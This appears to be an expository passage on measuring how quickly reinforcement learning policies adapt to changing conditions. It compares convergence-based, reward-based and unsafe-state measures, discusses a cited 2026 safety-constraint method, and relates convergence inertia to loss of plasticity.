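Measures based on convergence, including convergence inertia, count the rounds in which a policy picks the best arm for the current context. When the system has states, the best action depends on the current state, which depends on what the policy did earlier. Counting the rounds in which the policy picks the best action for the current state can hide serious failures. Suppose traffic surges and a policy runs too few servers for five minutes, then runs the right number but takes 20 more minutes to clear the backlog. Its convergence over those 25 minutes is 80 per cent, although users had slow responses throughout. A policy that instead ran one server too many for five minutes would also score 80 per cent, without any slowdown for users.

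Reward-based measures avoid this problem. Metzger and colleagues use the reward soon after the start, the final level of reward, the time to reach 90 per cent of that level, and the area between the reward curve and the final level. With the last two, a policy that levels off at a low reward can look fast if the engineer sets each policy's threshold by its own final level. It is fairer to use one threshold for all policies, based on the reward the service requires.

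Another approach counts unsafe states. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, asks whether an agent returns to safe behaviour within a required time after a change, which needs no knowledge of the best action. The method measures the size $A_t$ of each predicted change and the share $\bar v$ of unsafe rounds in the $H$ rounds after it. It then sets the agent's capacity to adapt at

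$$C = \text{Quantile}_q\{A_t : \bar v_{t:t+H} \le \eta\},$$

where $\eta$ is the tolerated share of unsafe rounds and a lower $q$ makes the limit more cautious. If a forecast change is larger than $C$, the system restricts the agent to safer actions in advance.

The idea suits services with delayed effects, since a backlog counts as unsafe for as long as it lasts. But the formula includes only changes from which the agent recovered, so an operator should also check the recovery rate for changes of each size. Tomashevskiy tested the method on a simulated car merging into traffic, where it reduced safety violations just after changes. The traffic conditions had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so they lasted two steps on average. The result is evidence that precautions help when traffic changes often, but it is hardly a test of recovery, because no context lasted long enough for the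 agent to adapt to it.

Convergence inertia is closely related to loss of plasticity in deep learning. *AltNet* defines a network as having lost plasticity if further training improves it less effectively than a freshly initialized one. Inertia makes a similar comparison between an experienced policy and a new one when its first time range is a cold start. A poor score on returning to a context could therefore come from either outdated knowledge or lost plasticity. Dohare and colleagues' robot would have scored badly after 20 million steps even without a shift. To separate the two causes, the engineer can run a second copy of the policy for the same number of steps in a single context. If that copy also declines, the problem is at least partly in the network, and a policy that forgets old data faster won't solve it.
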